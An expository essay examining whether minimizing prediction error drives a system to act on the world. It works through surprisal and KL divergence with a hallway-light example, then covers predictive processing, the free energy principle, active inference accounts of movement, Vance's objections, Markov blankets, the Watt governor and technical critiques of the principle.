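# Does minimizing prediction error push a system toward acting on the world?

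## Prediction error and the two ways to reduce it

Prediction error is the mismatch between what a system predicted and what it observed. Brains, weather models and language models all make predictions that later observations can contradict. A system can reduce the error either by changing its predictions to fit the observations or by changing the world so that the observations fit its predictions. For example, a person who expects a room to be cool and finds it warm can stop expecting it to be cool or open a window to cool it.

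According to a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy, brains reduce prediction error both by revising their predictions and by acting on the world to make those predictions come true, and perception and action are fundamentally the same activity. Some writers go further and conclude that any system good enough at predicting will eventually act on the world in this way. Whether that follows depends on details that are hard to understand without a little information theory.

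### Measuring the error

When a model gives probabilities, the standard measure of its error is surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Surprisal is zero if the model gave the outcome a probability of 1, about 0.693 nats if it gave 1/2, as for a fair coin toss, and about 4.6 nats if it gave 1/100. Log loss is the average surprisal over a dataset.

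Some of this loss comes from the model and some from the data. Write P for the frequencies with which things really happen and Q for the model's probabilities. The loss to expect is then −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), and it splits into two parts:

expected log loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) is the entropy of the data, which is the loss of a model whose probabilities match the true frequencies. D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)] is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra surprisal from using Q when the truth is P. Their sum is the model's loss, −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), because the terms in ln P cancel. The divergence is never negative. Since ln y ≤ y − 1, −D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)] is at most Σ [Q(x) − P(x)], which is zero because P and Q each sum to one. So the loss is never lower than the entropy, and the two are equal only when Q equals P.

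People who study how language models improve with size use the same split. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives it as an exact identity, with a minimum error that depends only on the task. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), successful training drives the divergence to zero and does not change the entropy. The minimum error is harder to measure than to define. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted it as a constant for each kind of data, but treating that constant as the entropy requires assumptions about what would happen with unlimited data and computing power.

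Learning changes Q, which appears only in the divergence, while action changes P, which appears in both terms. The lowest error that learning can reach also depends on the information available to the predictor. For example, a light on a timer looks random to a predictor without a clock, but perfectly regular if the predictor has one.

### A light and its switch

For example, suppose a hallway light is on half the time, at random, and a model always gives "on" a probability of 0.7. The surprisal is 0.357 nats when the light is on and 1.204 nats when it is off, so the average is 0.780 nats. This average falls if the model learns how often the light is on, if the system controls the switch so that the light is on 99% of the time, or if both happen.

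| | Light on | Model's probability of "on" | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 0.70 | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.780 |
| Learning only | 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Holding the switch only | 99% | 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.309 | 0.365 |
| Both | 99% | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |

Learning lowers the loss by 0.087 nats and then stops, because no model can do better on a light like this one. Holding the switch lowers the loss far more, even though the unchanged model then describes the light less accurately. The divergence rises from 0.087 to 0.309 nats, and the loss falls only because the entropy falls by more. Keeping the light on 70% of the time would lower both terms, the divergence to zero and the entropy to 0.611 nats. But while the model stays at 0.7, each additional percentage point of "on" time lowers the loss by about 0.0085 nats, up to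 100%. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the system toward the outcome to which the model assigns the highest probability, not toward the frequencies the model predicts.

The order of learning and acting also matters. If the model learns first and settles at 0.5, then "on" and "off" both give a loss of 0.693 nats, and holding the switch gains nothing until the model has learned again. Acting is worthwhile only if the model has stayed at 0.7, or if the process that picks the action takes later learning into account. After learning, a light that is off 99% of the time gives the same loss, 0.056 nats, as one that is on 99% of the time. Once the model can adapt, nothing in the loss favours light over darkness. This is the basis of the dark room problem, the best-known objection to these theories.

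### The theories of the predicting brain

Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that perception is unconscious inference. Predictive processing, the modern descendant of this idea, is the theory that the brain's core activity is reducing prediction error. The philosophers Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy both published influential general statements of the theory in 2013, Hohwy's in his book *The Predictive Mind*. Wiese (2014), in *Review of The Predictive Mind*, summarizes the book's central claim as the idea that one principle, prediction error minimization, covers perception, action and cognition. In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy compares the brain to a scientist whose hypothesis fits the data badly. The scientist can adjust the hypothesis or draw different samples, for instance by controlling better for confounds.

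The same prediction error is stronger evidence against a model when the signal is clean than when it is noisy, because noise alone can produce large errors. Statisticians express this through precision, the inverse of variance. If a model expects temperatures to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, being two degrees off adds 2 nats of surprisal. If it expects a standard deviation of four degrees, the same error adds an eighth of a nat. (Both figures leave out a term that depends only on the spread.) In predictive processing, precision is the brain's confidence in a prediction or a signal, and it determines which one prevails when they conflict.

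The free energy principle is the broader claim that any system that keeps its organization over time can be described as minimizing a quantity called free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed it from 2006 on. Active inference is the companion theory that action and perception both minimize free energy. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) describe perception as adjusting expectations to better predict incoming signals, and action as changing those signals.

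Hohwy treats prediction error minimization and the free energy principle as two names for one theory. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, think this is a mistake, and they have a point. The free energy principle applies to bacteria as well as brains and doesn't depend on any particular account of neurons, whereas predictive coding, the neural scheme that usually accompanies it, is a theory of how brains function. Evidence about the cortex could therefore refute predictive coding without refuting the free energy principle.

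Lundh (2026), reviewing the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, finds that it describes organisms as minimizing free energy, entropy, surprise, prediction error, uncertainty and the discrepancy between model and world. This vocabulary is confusing because these quantities are related but different.

### Variational free energy

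A generative model is a system's probabilistic model of how its observations come about, and it usually includes causes that the system cannot observe. The 0.7 for the hallway light could come from a model that gives a probability of 0.75 that the resident is at home, 0.9 that the light is on when she is in, and 0.1 that it is on when she is out. The probability of "on" is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and seeing the light on has a surprisal of 0.357 nats.

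To get that number one has to add up every possible cause. With two causes this is trivial. With the number of combinations that a brain faces it is hopeless, so a real system cannot compute its own surprisal. Variational free energy is a stand-in that it can compute. It takes the generative model p(o, s), where o is the observation and s the hidden causes, together with a working guess q(s) about those causes:

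F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Because p(o, s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), this splits into

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

The first term is the divergence of the guess from the exact Bayesian posterior, p(s|o), and the second is the surprisal. Because a divergence cannot be negative, the free energy F is never smaller than the surprisal, so it is an upper bound on surprisal. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) derives the same bound using Jensen's inequality instead. Machine learning has long used this quantity with the sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound". *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that minimizing variational free energy is the same as maximizing the evidence lower bound.

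In the hallway, suppose the light is on and the guessed probability that the resident is home is still 0.75. The free energy is 0.655 nats, nearly twice the surprisal. Changing the guess to the exact posterior, 0.964, lowers the free energy to the surprisal, 0.357 nats, and no other guess can lower it further.

Bruineberg and colleagues build on this, arguing that perception only closes the gap between free energy and surprisal, and that an organism has to act to lower its surprisal. In their example, a person with a temperature of 39.8 °C could adjust her internal expectations until she expected exactly that temperature, but she would not survive for long. According to *What is value*, internal states minimize the free energy of observations already made, while action selects whichever next observation has the lowest free energy on average.

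The argument is correct, but it assumes that the model stays fixed. The divergence in free energy compares a guess about hidden causes with the best available guess. The divergence in the log loss compares the whole model with the world. Learning can reduce this second divergence, and with it the average surprisal, as it did when the hallway model moved from 0.7 to 0.5. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) therefore lists three ways to lower free energy, by changing beliefs, the parameters of the generative model, or the world. Bruineberg and colleagues can say that only action lowers surprisal because they measure it against the conditions a body needs in order to live, which learning cannot change. A predictor without a body to keep alive may have no such fixed standard.

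### What counts as acting

"Acting on the world" can mean at least three things, and an argument that establishes only a weaker sense may seem to establish a stronger one.

Suppose the hallway predictor shows its forecast on a wall panel, and a resident who reads "70% on" leaves the light on. The predictor has acted in the sense that its output had an effect, and thermometers act in the same sense.

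A system may instead produce its outputs because of how they affect later error. Suppose an engineer runs a thousand slightly different copies of the predictor, each in its own hallway, keeps the copies with the lowest loss, varies them a little and repeats. Copies whose panels happen to nudge residents into leaving the light on will have lower loss. After enough rounds, the surviving predictors steer people, even if no part of them represents a goal or a resident.

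Planning toward goals requires more components. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes an active inference agent that has a distribution over the states it is meant to bring about, a forward model of how the environment would change under each possible action, and a model of what it would then observe. The agent uses these to simulate many possible futures, scores each immediate action by its expected free energy (a measure that combines preferred outcomes with expected information gain), and picks an action with a low score.

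In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a definition that helps to tell such cases apart. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. If the residents began doing the opposite of whatever the panel suggests, a forecaster that nobody retrains would show what it showed before, but the planner would change its output once its forward model reflected the change. The engineer's thousand predictors are harder to classify. Each copy would behave as before, but the next rounds of selection would favour different copies, so whether the system is an agent depends on whether it includes the engineer's procedure.

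Three questions follow, and they apply to any predictor, living or artificial.

Systems differ in whether they have a feedback path, a causal route from their outputs to the data that determine their error. The wall panel has one through the resident, but a language model being trained on a fixed body of text does not, because its outputs cannot change the text.

Does training or planning favour some outputs because of their effects on the world through that path, including effects on later error? A path alone is not enough. If the engineer had tuned the panel only on old records from hallways without panels, the panel would still influence residents, but nothing would have favoured outputs because of that influence.

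Revising a prediction is often easier than acting to fulfil it, and in the hallway, revision removed the gain from holding the switch. For the system to act instead, something has to keep the prediction fixed. Friston and colleagues show this in their 2009 simulation of an agent whose model predicted that it would travel along a Lorenz attractor, a looping, chaotic path. Without the agent's action, everything in the environment came to rest. But the agent's expectations had a very high precision, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.00034, so the evidence barely changed them, and the agent removed the error by moving along the path. With action switched off, it wandered around the resting point. The modellers chose that precision. An animal's fixed expectation of a body temperature near 37 °C must have some other origin, and anyone who expects a trained predictor to act for the same reason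 has to explain what would hold its predictions fixed.

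## How a prediction can move a body

Active inference uses proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how far each muscle is stretched, to explain how animals move. According to *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012), the signals from the motor cortex to the spinal cord are predictions of proprioceptive input, and the brain never sends commands to the muscles.

### From prediction to movement

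On this account, someone reaching for a cup starts with a general prediction that her hand is on its way there. Her brain's generative model turns this into more specific predictions, ending with how stretched each muscle of the arm would be during such a movement. But her hand is still on the table, so her muscle spindles (stretch receptors inside the muscles) send signals that fit a resting arm. The predictions and the spindle signals meet in the spinal cord at the alpha motor neurons, which make muscles contract. The mismatch sets how fast these neurons fire. The muscles contract and the arm moves, which shrinks the mismatch by bringing the spindle signals closer to the predicted ones.

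The knee jerk depends on the same kind of circuit, a reflex arc. A tap on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle, the spindles fire, and the motor neurons contract the muscle until the spindles return to their original state. The reflex arc removes the difference between the sensory signal and the prediction, whether the signal has changed, as in a knee jerk, or the prediction has, as in a voluntary movement. Prediction errors elsewhere in the nervous system travel upward and correct the prediction, but Adams and colleagues hold that the motor system fulfils its proprioceptive predictions instead of correcting them.

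A command specifies how hard a muscle should pull, whereas a prediction specifies where the arm will be, and the pull needed to get it there depends on where the arm is now. Adams and colleagues cite experiments by Graziano in which stimulating a point in a monkey's motor cortex activated either the biceps or the triceps, depending on how far the arm was bent. Half a second of stimulation brought the arm to a specific place from any starting position. This is what one would expect if the cortex specified destinations, though they acknowledge that such long stimulation is unnatural and may override the cortex's ordinary output.

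Adams and colleagues' main evidence is anatomical. In the visual cortex, the connections thought to carry predictions spread widely and modulate their targets more than they drive them. Adams and colleagues find that descending motor connections mostly share these features, though the cortical layers where they begin are a partial exception. The similarity is striking, but it is indirect evidence that descending motor connections also carry predictions.

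The main rival theory is optimal control. It holds that the brain computes motor commands with an inverse model, which works backward from a desired outcome to the muscle activity that would produce it. Active inference leaves that backward step to the reflex arc. In the equations, an action a changes so as to reduce the sensory error that it can affect:

da/dt = −κ × (∂s/∂a) × Π × (s − ŝ)

Here s is the sensed value, ŝ the predicted value, Π the precision of the sensory signal, and κ a constant that sets the speed. The term ∂s/∂a is the change in sensation that a small change in action produces. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023) treats this term as a built-in assumption about what the agent's own actions do, and repeats the nickname "action by self-fulfilling prophecy" for the whole scheme.

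*The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) simulates a small agent that follows this rule on a line where temperature depends only on position. In the agent's generative model, its temperature drifts to 4 degrees by itself, which is false. The agent starts at 20 degrees and at first cannot move. It estimates its temperature correctly when its sensory signals have far more precision than its model, but its estimate settles somewhere between 4 and 20 when the two have equal precision. Once it can act, it moves along the line until its temperature is 4 degrees, and the prediction error disappears.

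### Why the evidence of stillness has to lose

When a movement starts, the prediction is false, and sensory signals from the body are good evidence against it. Suppose the arm is at 0 degrees and the brain predicts 30. Before the arm moves, the best estimate of its position is the average of the two angles, weighted by precision. If the sensory signal is nine times as precise as the prediction, the estimate is 3 degrees, and the reflex arc has an error of only 3 degrees to cancel. If the two are equally precise, the estimate is 15 degrees. If the prediction is nine times as precise as the signal, the estimate is 27 degrees, and the spinal cord receives an error almost as large as the intended movement.

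Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that, to move, the brain must temporarily lower the precision of the evidence that the body is still. They identify this with sensory attenuation, the finding that people feel the effects of their own movements less strongly, which is why it is hard to tickle oneself.

Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that can press with some force, which it senses through both proprioception and touch. Touch also responds to outside forces. The more force the agent believes it is producing, the less precision its sensory errors have, and a parameter γ sets how steeply precision drops. They briefly gave the agent a prior belief that it was pressing. With γ at 6, it pressed as predicted. With γ at 2, its estimate of its own force followed the sensory evidence that it was still, and the movement largely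 failed. Brown and colleagues describe this result as a failure to move in one place, and put the movement at about half its maximum in another. The movement faded further at lower values of γ.

Raising the precision of the predictions also restores movement when attenuation is missing. In a simulation of this, the agent pressed normally and sensed the force accurately, but wrongly inferred that something outside was pushing back. Its sensors always registered slightly less force than it predicted, because the reflex needs that difference to engage. Without attenuation, this small error was so precise that the agent had to explain it, and it did so by inferring an opposing force. Brown and colleagues compare this to delusions of outside control in schizophrenia. When people try to reproduce a force they have just felt by pressing directly on themselves, most press too hard, but people with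 schizophrenia overshoot less. The simulations reproduced both patterns.

However, sensory precision cannot fall everywhere, because it also multiplies the error in the equation for action. A general fall would weaken the reflex as well as the sensory evidence. Brown and colleagues suggest, in an anatomical sketch they call speculative, that attenuation acts on error signals in the thalamus, a relay on the way to the cortex, while spinal motor neurons continue to respond to their own error signals.

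Wiese (2017) argues in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* that if active inference is right, a brain can start a movement only by misrepresenting the state of its body. In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger calls the start of an action "a functionally adequate form of self-deception".

There is good evidence that attenuation happens. The older explanation is that the brain predicts the touch that its own movement will cause and discounts it. Brown and colleagues object that people also become less sensitive to touches that an experimenter applies while they move, and even to touches up to 400 milliseconds before they move, which the brain could not predict from a copy of its motor command. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence from recordings of the brain's response to electrical stimulation of a nerve in the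 arm, which shrinks before the muscles become active. In patients with Parkinson's disease who have trouble starting movements, the response shrinks less or not at all, and medication that acts on dopamine restores the effect.

It is much less clear that movement requires attenuation, the claim that sets active inference apart. The response to nerve stimulation also shrinks when someone else moves the limb, and a passive movement does not require a prediction to override sensory evidence. The medication for Parkinson's disease changes many things besides sensory precision. In one of Limanowski and colleagues' simulations, raising sensory precision mainly exaggerated the tendon reflexes, while pointing movements stayed fairly normal. That model differs from Brown and colleagues', but the result fits poorly with the idea that unattenuated evidence prevents movement.

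### The mountain car

The agents described so far were given their predictions. In 2009, Friston and colleagues simulated an agent that learned its predictions, using a standard test for learning algorithms in which a car in a valley has to park at the top of a hill. The car's engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope and use the momentum.

The modellers first modified the valley by adding forces that depended on the car's position and speed. They tuned these forces until the car ended up at the parking place without any driving, rolling away from it first where necessary. They then disabled the agent's ability to act and ran 16 trials in this valley. In each trial, a random push disturbed the car, and the agent learned the law of motion that produced what it sensed. It already had the correct form of the law and had to learn only the parameters,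 which ended up close to the true ones.

For the test, the modellers removed the extra forces, switched learning off and switched action on. The agent still expected the forces, and its actions supplied them. The car backed up the opposite slope, gathered speed, climbed to the parking place and stayed there. Staying there took a little continuous force because the car would otherwise have slid back. It did the same in a simulated wind. As the modellers lowered the precision of the learned expectations, the car first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then kept rocking at the bottom of the valley, and finally stopped acting against gravity.

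The simulation shows that a goal can take the form of an expectation about how things move, and that an agent can reach it without computing rewards while it acts. The agent even moved away from its goal to reach it, although it never compared plans. But the goal came from the training valley. If the agent had learned in the ordinary valley, it would have expected the car to settle at the bottom, and its actions would have kept the car there. Friston and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they did all the hard work when they designed the controlled environment. They grant that this may be true, but reply that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent," and that the agent still had no need to optimize a policy.

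That reply fairly describes what the agent computes, but it doesn't support the idea that prediction generates goals. The modellers chose a target and searched for the forces that would bring the car to it, and this search took the place of a reward. In a later version of the task, in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the agent finds the parking place almost immediately, but only after it is given a cost function. The contrast with reward learning has also narrowed. *Decision, Inference, and Information* shows that if an agent has no prior leaning toward any action, active inference produces the same behaviour as a standard kind of reward learning that also favours varied actions.

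Switching learning off also mattered. If the agent had kept learning in the ordinary valley, it could have discovered that the extra forces were gone and revised the expectations that drove it up the hill. Friston and colleagues say it would be interesting to see the agent adapt, but they did not test this.

### Vance's objections

The philosopher Jona Vance accepts that the brain minimizes prediction error but rejects this account of movement. In *Action Prevents Error*, Vance (2017) notes that, on this account, the same pathways carry both predictions that the body should fulfil and predictions that the senses should correct, so something must determine which kind a given prediction is. Hohwy suggests that the predictions behind action are counterfactual and describe what one would feel if one moved. Vance replies that such a prediction is true even while the arm lies still, so it produces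 no error and no movement.

The standard answer is the balance of precision, but Vance thinks it fails once a movement is under way. A reaching hand needs constant correction, so the brain has to track the arm's actual position. With a single pathway, the same neurons would have to switch rapidly between predicting the intended path and the actual position, and it is unclear how they would retain the intended path while predicting the actual position.

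Vance's other objections concern people who have lost proprioceptive feedback from their limbs through nerve damage but can still move them. Adams and colleagues had already argued that in such patients a descending prediction still activates the motor neurons when no signal comes back, and that vision can partly make up for the loss. Vance grants this, but points out that without spindle signals to subtract, the entire prediction becomes the error. The same prediction should then drive the muscles very differently, and the movements should go wrong.

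Often they do, but one patient, G.O., could still draw figures of eight in the air and drive his old car, though he could not learn to drive a new one. In 2003, Messier and colleagues studied another patient, who reached for remembered targets with his eyes closed. He made much larger errors than healthy people at slow and natural speeds, but was as accurate as they were at high speed. Relearned predictions might explain this accuracy, but Vance knows of no evidence that patients go through a relearning period, and G.O.'s trouble with the new car suggests that he was poor at relearning.

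Vance also argues that these patients should still feel their limbs, because the same predictions supposedly produce both the movement and the feeling. This objection is weaker, since it depends on a further theory about where conscious feeling comes from.

Vance's alternative borrows from optimal control and gives motor commands their own channel. A copy of each command goes to the system that predicts sensations, which uses it to predict what the movement will feel like. The movement then makes the prediction come true, which prevents an error. Commands and predictions can run at the same time, so the brain can track the arm while moving it. Patients without feedback still have motor commands, and they do best in fast movements because feedback contributes least to fast movements in everyone.

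Proponents of active inference do not appear to have answered Vance directly, though some of their later work bears on the problem. *Computational psychiatry* suggests that the brain alternates between acting and updating its beliefs about four times a second. This proposal includes the switching that Vance finds implausible, and it does not explain how the brain keeps the intended path while switching. The layered models that Limanowski and colleagues describe come closer to an answer. A high level holds the current target, a lower one holds a sequence of hand positions, and only the lowest deals with continuous movement, so the goal could persist while the estimate of the arm changes. But this does not explain how the patients without feedback move so accurately.

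Vance's alternative accounts for the patients better, but it gives prediction error a much smaller role in action. The brain predicts a movement only because it has issued a command, so without the command there would be no error for the movement to prevent. Something other than prediction error must therefore select the command.

### What has to be in place

Even if Adams and colleagues are right about the spinal cord, a reflex arc can cancel only proprioceptive errors. A person who predicts that the hallway light is on can therefore turn it on only if she also predicts how her arm will feel as it reaches for the switch, which requires a model that connects the light to her own body.

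The reflex arc must also push in the right direction. The temperature-seeking agent could move toward 4 degrees because its designers gave it the correct relation between its movements and its sensations. *The free energy principle for action and perception* assumes that this relation is hard-wired. If someone reversed it, the same rule would make the error grow, and nothing in the rule would correct this. The reflex therefore fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, and evolution, development or an engineer must match the reflex to its effects.

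Finally, the system must not revise its prediction to fit the evidence before the body has moved. In most of these simulations, the modellers ensured this by choosing the precisions or switching off learning. It can also develop through training. In *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, minimizing free energy was enough for simulated robots to learn when to attenuate their senses. Their movements, however, depended on a PID controller, a standard engineering device that drives a motor until the measured value matches the target. The robots learned to maintain a prediction despite the evidence, but they did not have to learn to turn it into movement because the controller already did that. A weather model has no such controller, so even when it predicts rain with high confidence, its errors can change only the forecast.

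## The claim that whatever persists must act to avoid surprise

The free energy principle comes with an argument that starts from the fact that some things last and concludes that they act to avoid surprise. The argument doesn't require them to have muscles or nerves. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) presents active inference as an account of "the inevitable existence of agency" in worlds like ours, and extends the reasoning to everything "from rocks to rockstars". The argument has six steps.

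1. A system that lasts keeps returning to a limited set of states. A rabbit, for example, spends its life eating, sheltering, sleeping and mating.
2. The share of time the system spends in each state defines a probability distribution, which serves as a model of the system. Its usual states are probable under this model.
3. The system's usual states therefore have low surprisal.
4. A boundary separates the system from its surroundings. The outside affects the inside only through sensory states, and the inside affects the outside only through active states.
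5. Disturbances keep pushing the system away from its usual states, and it keeps coming back. Its internal and active states must therefore tend to change in ways that lower surprisal.
6. The internal states carry information about causes outside, so one can read them as a guess about those causes. The system then minimizes variational free energy, by perceiving and by acting.

### Low surprisal by definition

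The first three steps are hard to deny because they are nearly true by definition. If the model consists of the system's own long-run frequencies, the divergence between model and world is zero, and the average surprisal equals the entropy. Low average surprisal then means only that the system spends most of its time in a few states, so a stone at the bottom of a well has lower average surprisal than a rabbit.

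In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) openly move from a description to a norm. They first describe adaptive animals as occupying their characteristic states, then add that occupying those states is enough to be adaptive. Their example is body temperature, where readings far from 37 °C are both surprising and dangerous.

In that example the common states are also the healthy ones, but this is not always so. Pacific salmon spawn once and die, so spawning is one of the rarest things a salmon does, yet no line of salmon could last without it. The philosopher Matteo Colombo has criticized the principle for conflating probability with adaptive value, and the salmon example supports his criticism. Something other than frequency has to determine which states are good for an animal.

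### Markov blankets

The boundary in the argument is a Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 to simplify probability calculations. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, explain it with a burglar alarm. Movement by a burglar or a cat can set off the alarm, and so can a power surge. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

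To estimate whether John will call, one needs to know only whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. These two variables are the Markov blanket of his call. Once they are known, information about the burglar, the cat, the surge or Gloria doesn't improve the estimate. In general, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of "movement" includes the power surge because both can set off the alarm. If the alarm is ringing and there was no surge, movement is more likely.

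Friston turned this tool into a physical boundary. In a 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", particles drifted through a viscous fluid and affected their near neighbours, but a third could not exert electrochemical force on the others. Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and identified their blanket from the network of electrochemical influences. Blanket particles that received influences from outside counted as sensory, and the rest as active. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

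Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues object that this boundary depends on the modeller's choices. Friston left the Newtonian forces between the particles out of his network, and a different threshold for what counts as an influence would have produced a different network. The particles also interacted only at short range, so the blanket's ring shape is unsurprising.

Their other example is the knee jerk. Both a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can make the same spinal neurons fire. In a simple model, this shared effect puts the hammer in the command's Markov blanket, so the hammer counts as one of the patient's sensory states. Adding the tendon and its nerve signal to the model would put the hammer outside the blanket. Biologists know from looking at cells that they have membranes, but the mathematics gives a boundary only after someone has chosen a model. *Redressing the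 Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) also places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", and argues that a system can work out the consequences of its actions only if it represents its own boundary. A system can have a blanket without representing its boundary.

### A marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl of syrup shows what it means for a system's motion to lower surprisal. Suppose vibrations keep jostling the marble. At a distance x from the bottom, the slope pulls it back at speed kx, so that

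dx/dt = −kx + noise

Over a long time, the marble's positions follow a bell curve with variance Γ/k, where Γ is the strength of the noise. The slope of ln p(x) is then −kx/Γ, and multiplying it by Γ gives −kx, which is exactly the pull of the bowl. The pull therefore always points toward lower surprisal. The general version, which holds under certain assumptions about the noise, is

f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ ln p(x)

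where f is the average motion and R describes solenoidal flow, which circulates among equally probable states.

In this example the bowl determines the probabilities, which do not themselves move the marble. If someone slides the bowl a metre to the left, the marble settles at the new bottom and does not return to its old place, however surprising its new position is under the old frequencies. A person who walks into a cold room shivers because her body has a mechanism that responds to cold, but the equation holds for the marble without any such mechanism. Once the marble has settled into its long-run pattern, its average surprisal stays constant, because the jostling raises it as fast as the pull lowers it.

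In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and says that its proponents accept this. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that none of his valid criticisms is strong, and that active inference could remain useful even if it fails as a general theory of agency, just as Newtonian mechanics has remained useful. This is a fair defence of the principle as a modelling tool, but a tautology gives no reason to expect any action beyond what a system's mechanics would already produce.

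### The Watt governor

It is also unclear whether the model in the argument belongs to the system or to the person describing it. James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, is a good test case. The engine turns a vertical shaft that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without internal representations.

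Nevertheless, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, managed to describe it as minimizing prediction error. They wrote a generative model for it:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

ψ is the angle of the governor's arms, which the governor supposedly observes, and x is the hidden state behind it. ψ₀ is the angle at which the engine balances its load, and z and w are noise. The constant α sets how strongly the model predicts a return to ψ₀. Baltieri and colleagues made α very large, which keeps the prediction at ψ₀ whatever the actual angle of the arms. Only action can then reduce the error. The rule for that action is the same one that moves an arm in active inference, with ψ as the sensed value and ψ₀ as the predicted value. With suitable constants, it is also the standard engineering equation for the engine's flywheel near its steady speed.

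Baltieri and colleagues do not conclude that the governor makes predictions. The noise terms and α express a modeller's uncertainty and assumptions, and they call it a "category mistake" to look for them inside the machine. They note that one could just as well call the engine the agent and the governor its environment. In models of this kind, a large α describes a system that regulates something, while a small one describes a passive observer that only infers. The weight of the balls and the geometry of the linkage, both chosen by an engineer, hold the real governor to its target. The governor fits the free energy description but, like the reflex arc, fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, since with a reversed linkage it would simply drive the engine faster and faster.

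Brains may be different. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model, as the governor is to an outside observer, from having one. On its account, the claim that a system has a model is warranted if it leads to new predictions that researchers can test. For example, in research on vision, Parr and colleagues compared several generative models that a brain might be using by how well each predicted both brain activity and eye movements. Such results could show that a brain has a generative model, but the fact that it persists could not.

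### The technical criticisms

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) went through the original derivation step by step and found that different papers had defined the Markov blanket in two ways. One definition requires that internal and external variables never directly influence each other. The other is statistical, and requires that they carry no further information about each other once the blanket is known. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy each definition but not the other, so showing that a physical barrier exists does not establish the statistical one. They also found that one published set of assumptions stops sensory states from directly influencing internal states, and active states from directly influencing the outside, which makes it hard to see in what sense those states are sensory or active.

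Biehl and colleagues' most serious objection is to the step from motion to inference. The original paper asserted that the internal states always encode some guess about the outside for which the system's motion is a descent on free energy. Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples that satisfy both definitions of the blanket, so the argument as originally stated does not guarantee inference. If the guess may also depend on the sensory and active states, the assertion becomes trivially true, because one can define the guess as the correct posterior and so assume inference by definition. They leave open whether someone can repair the argument, and they note that their criticism does not affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy.

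Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) responded in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* by discussing solenoidal coupling between groups of states and the difference between exact and approximate inference. According to Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, Friston's group partly acknowledged the inconsistent definitions and now states more detailed constraints. These constraints may make the derivation valid for systems that meet them, but the argument then no longer covers everything that persists.

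Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how general and informative the principle is in simple linear systems. They concluded that its free energy gradients, which describe averages over many possible histories, are uninformative about what a particular agent does. Similarly, if a thousand people pace up and down a corridor, their average position stays near the middle, but nobody could work out from that average where any one person is heading.

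*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) replies that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpreted surprisal and free energy, especially their gradients, but it also discusses a real ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of a system's most probable state. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts the critics' derivations on two points as "largely correct".

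*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2023), by Friston and his colleagues, restates the principle in terms of paths through time and separates ordinary systems from "strange" ones. In a strange system, active states influence internal states only through their sensory effects, so the system can be described as inferring its own actions. The paper reserves apparent agency for systems of this kind, which is a much narrower claim than "from rocks to rockstars". Since ordinary systems persist too, this account makes agency depend on how a system's parts connect.

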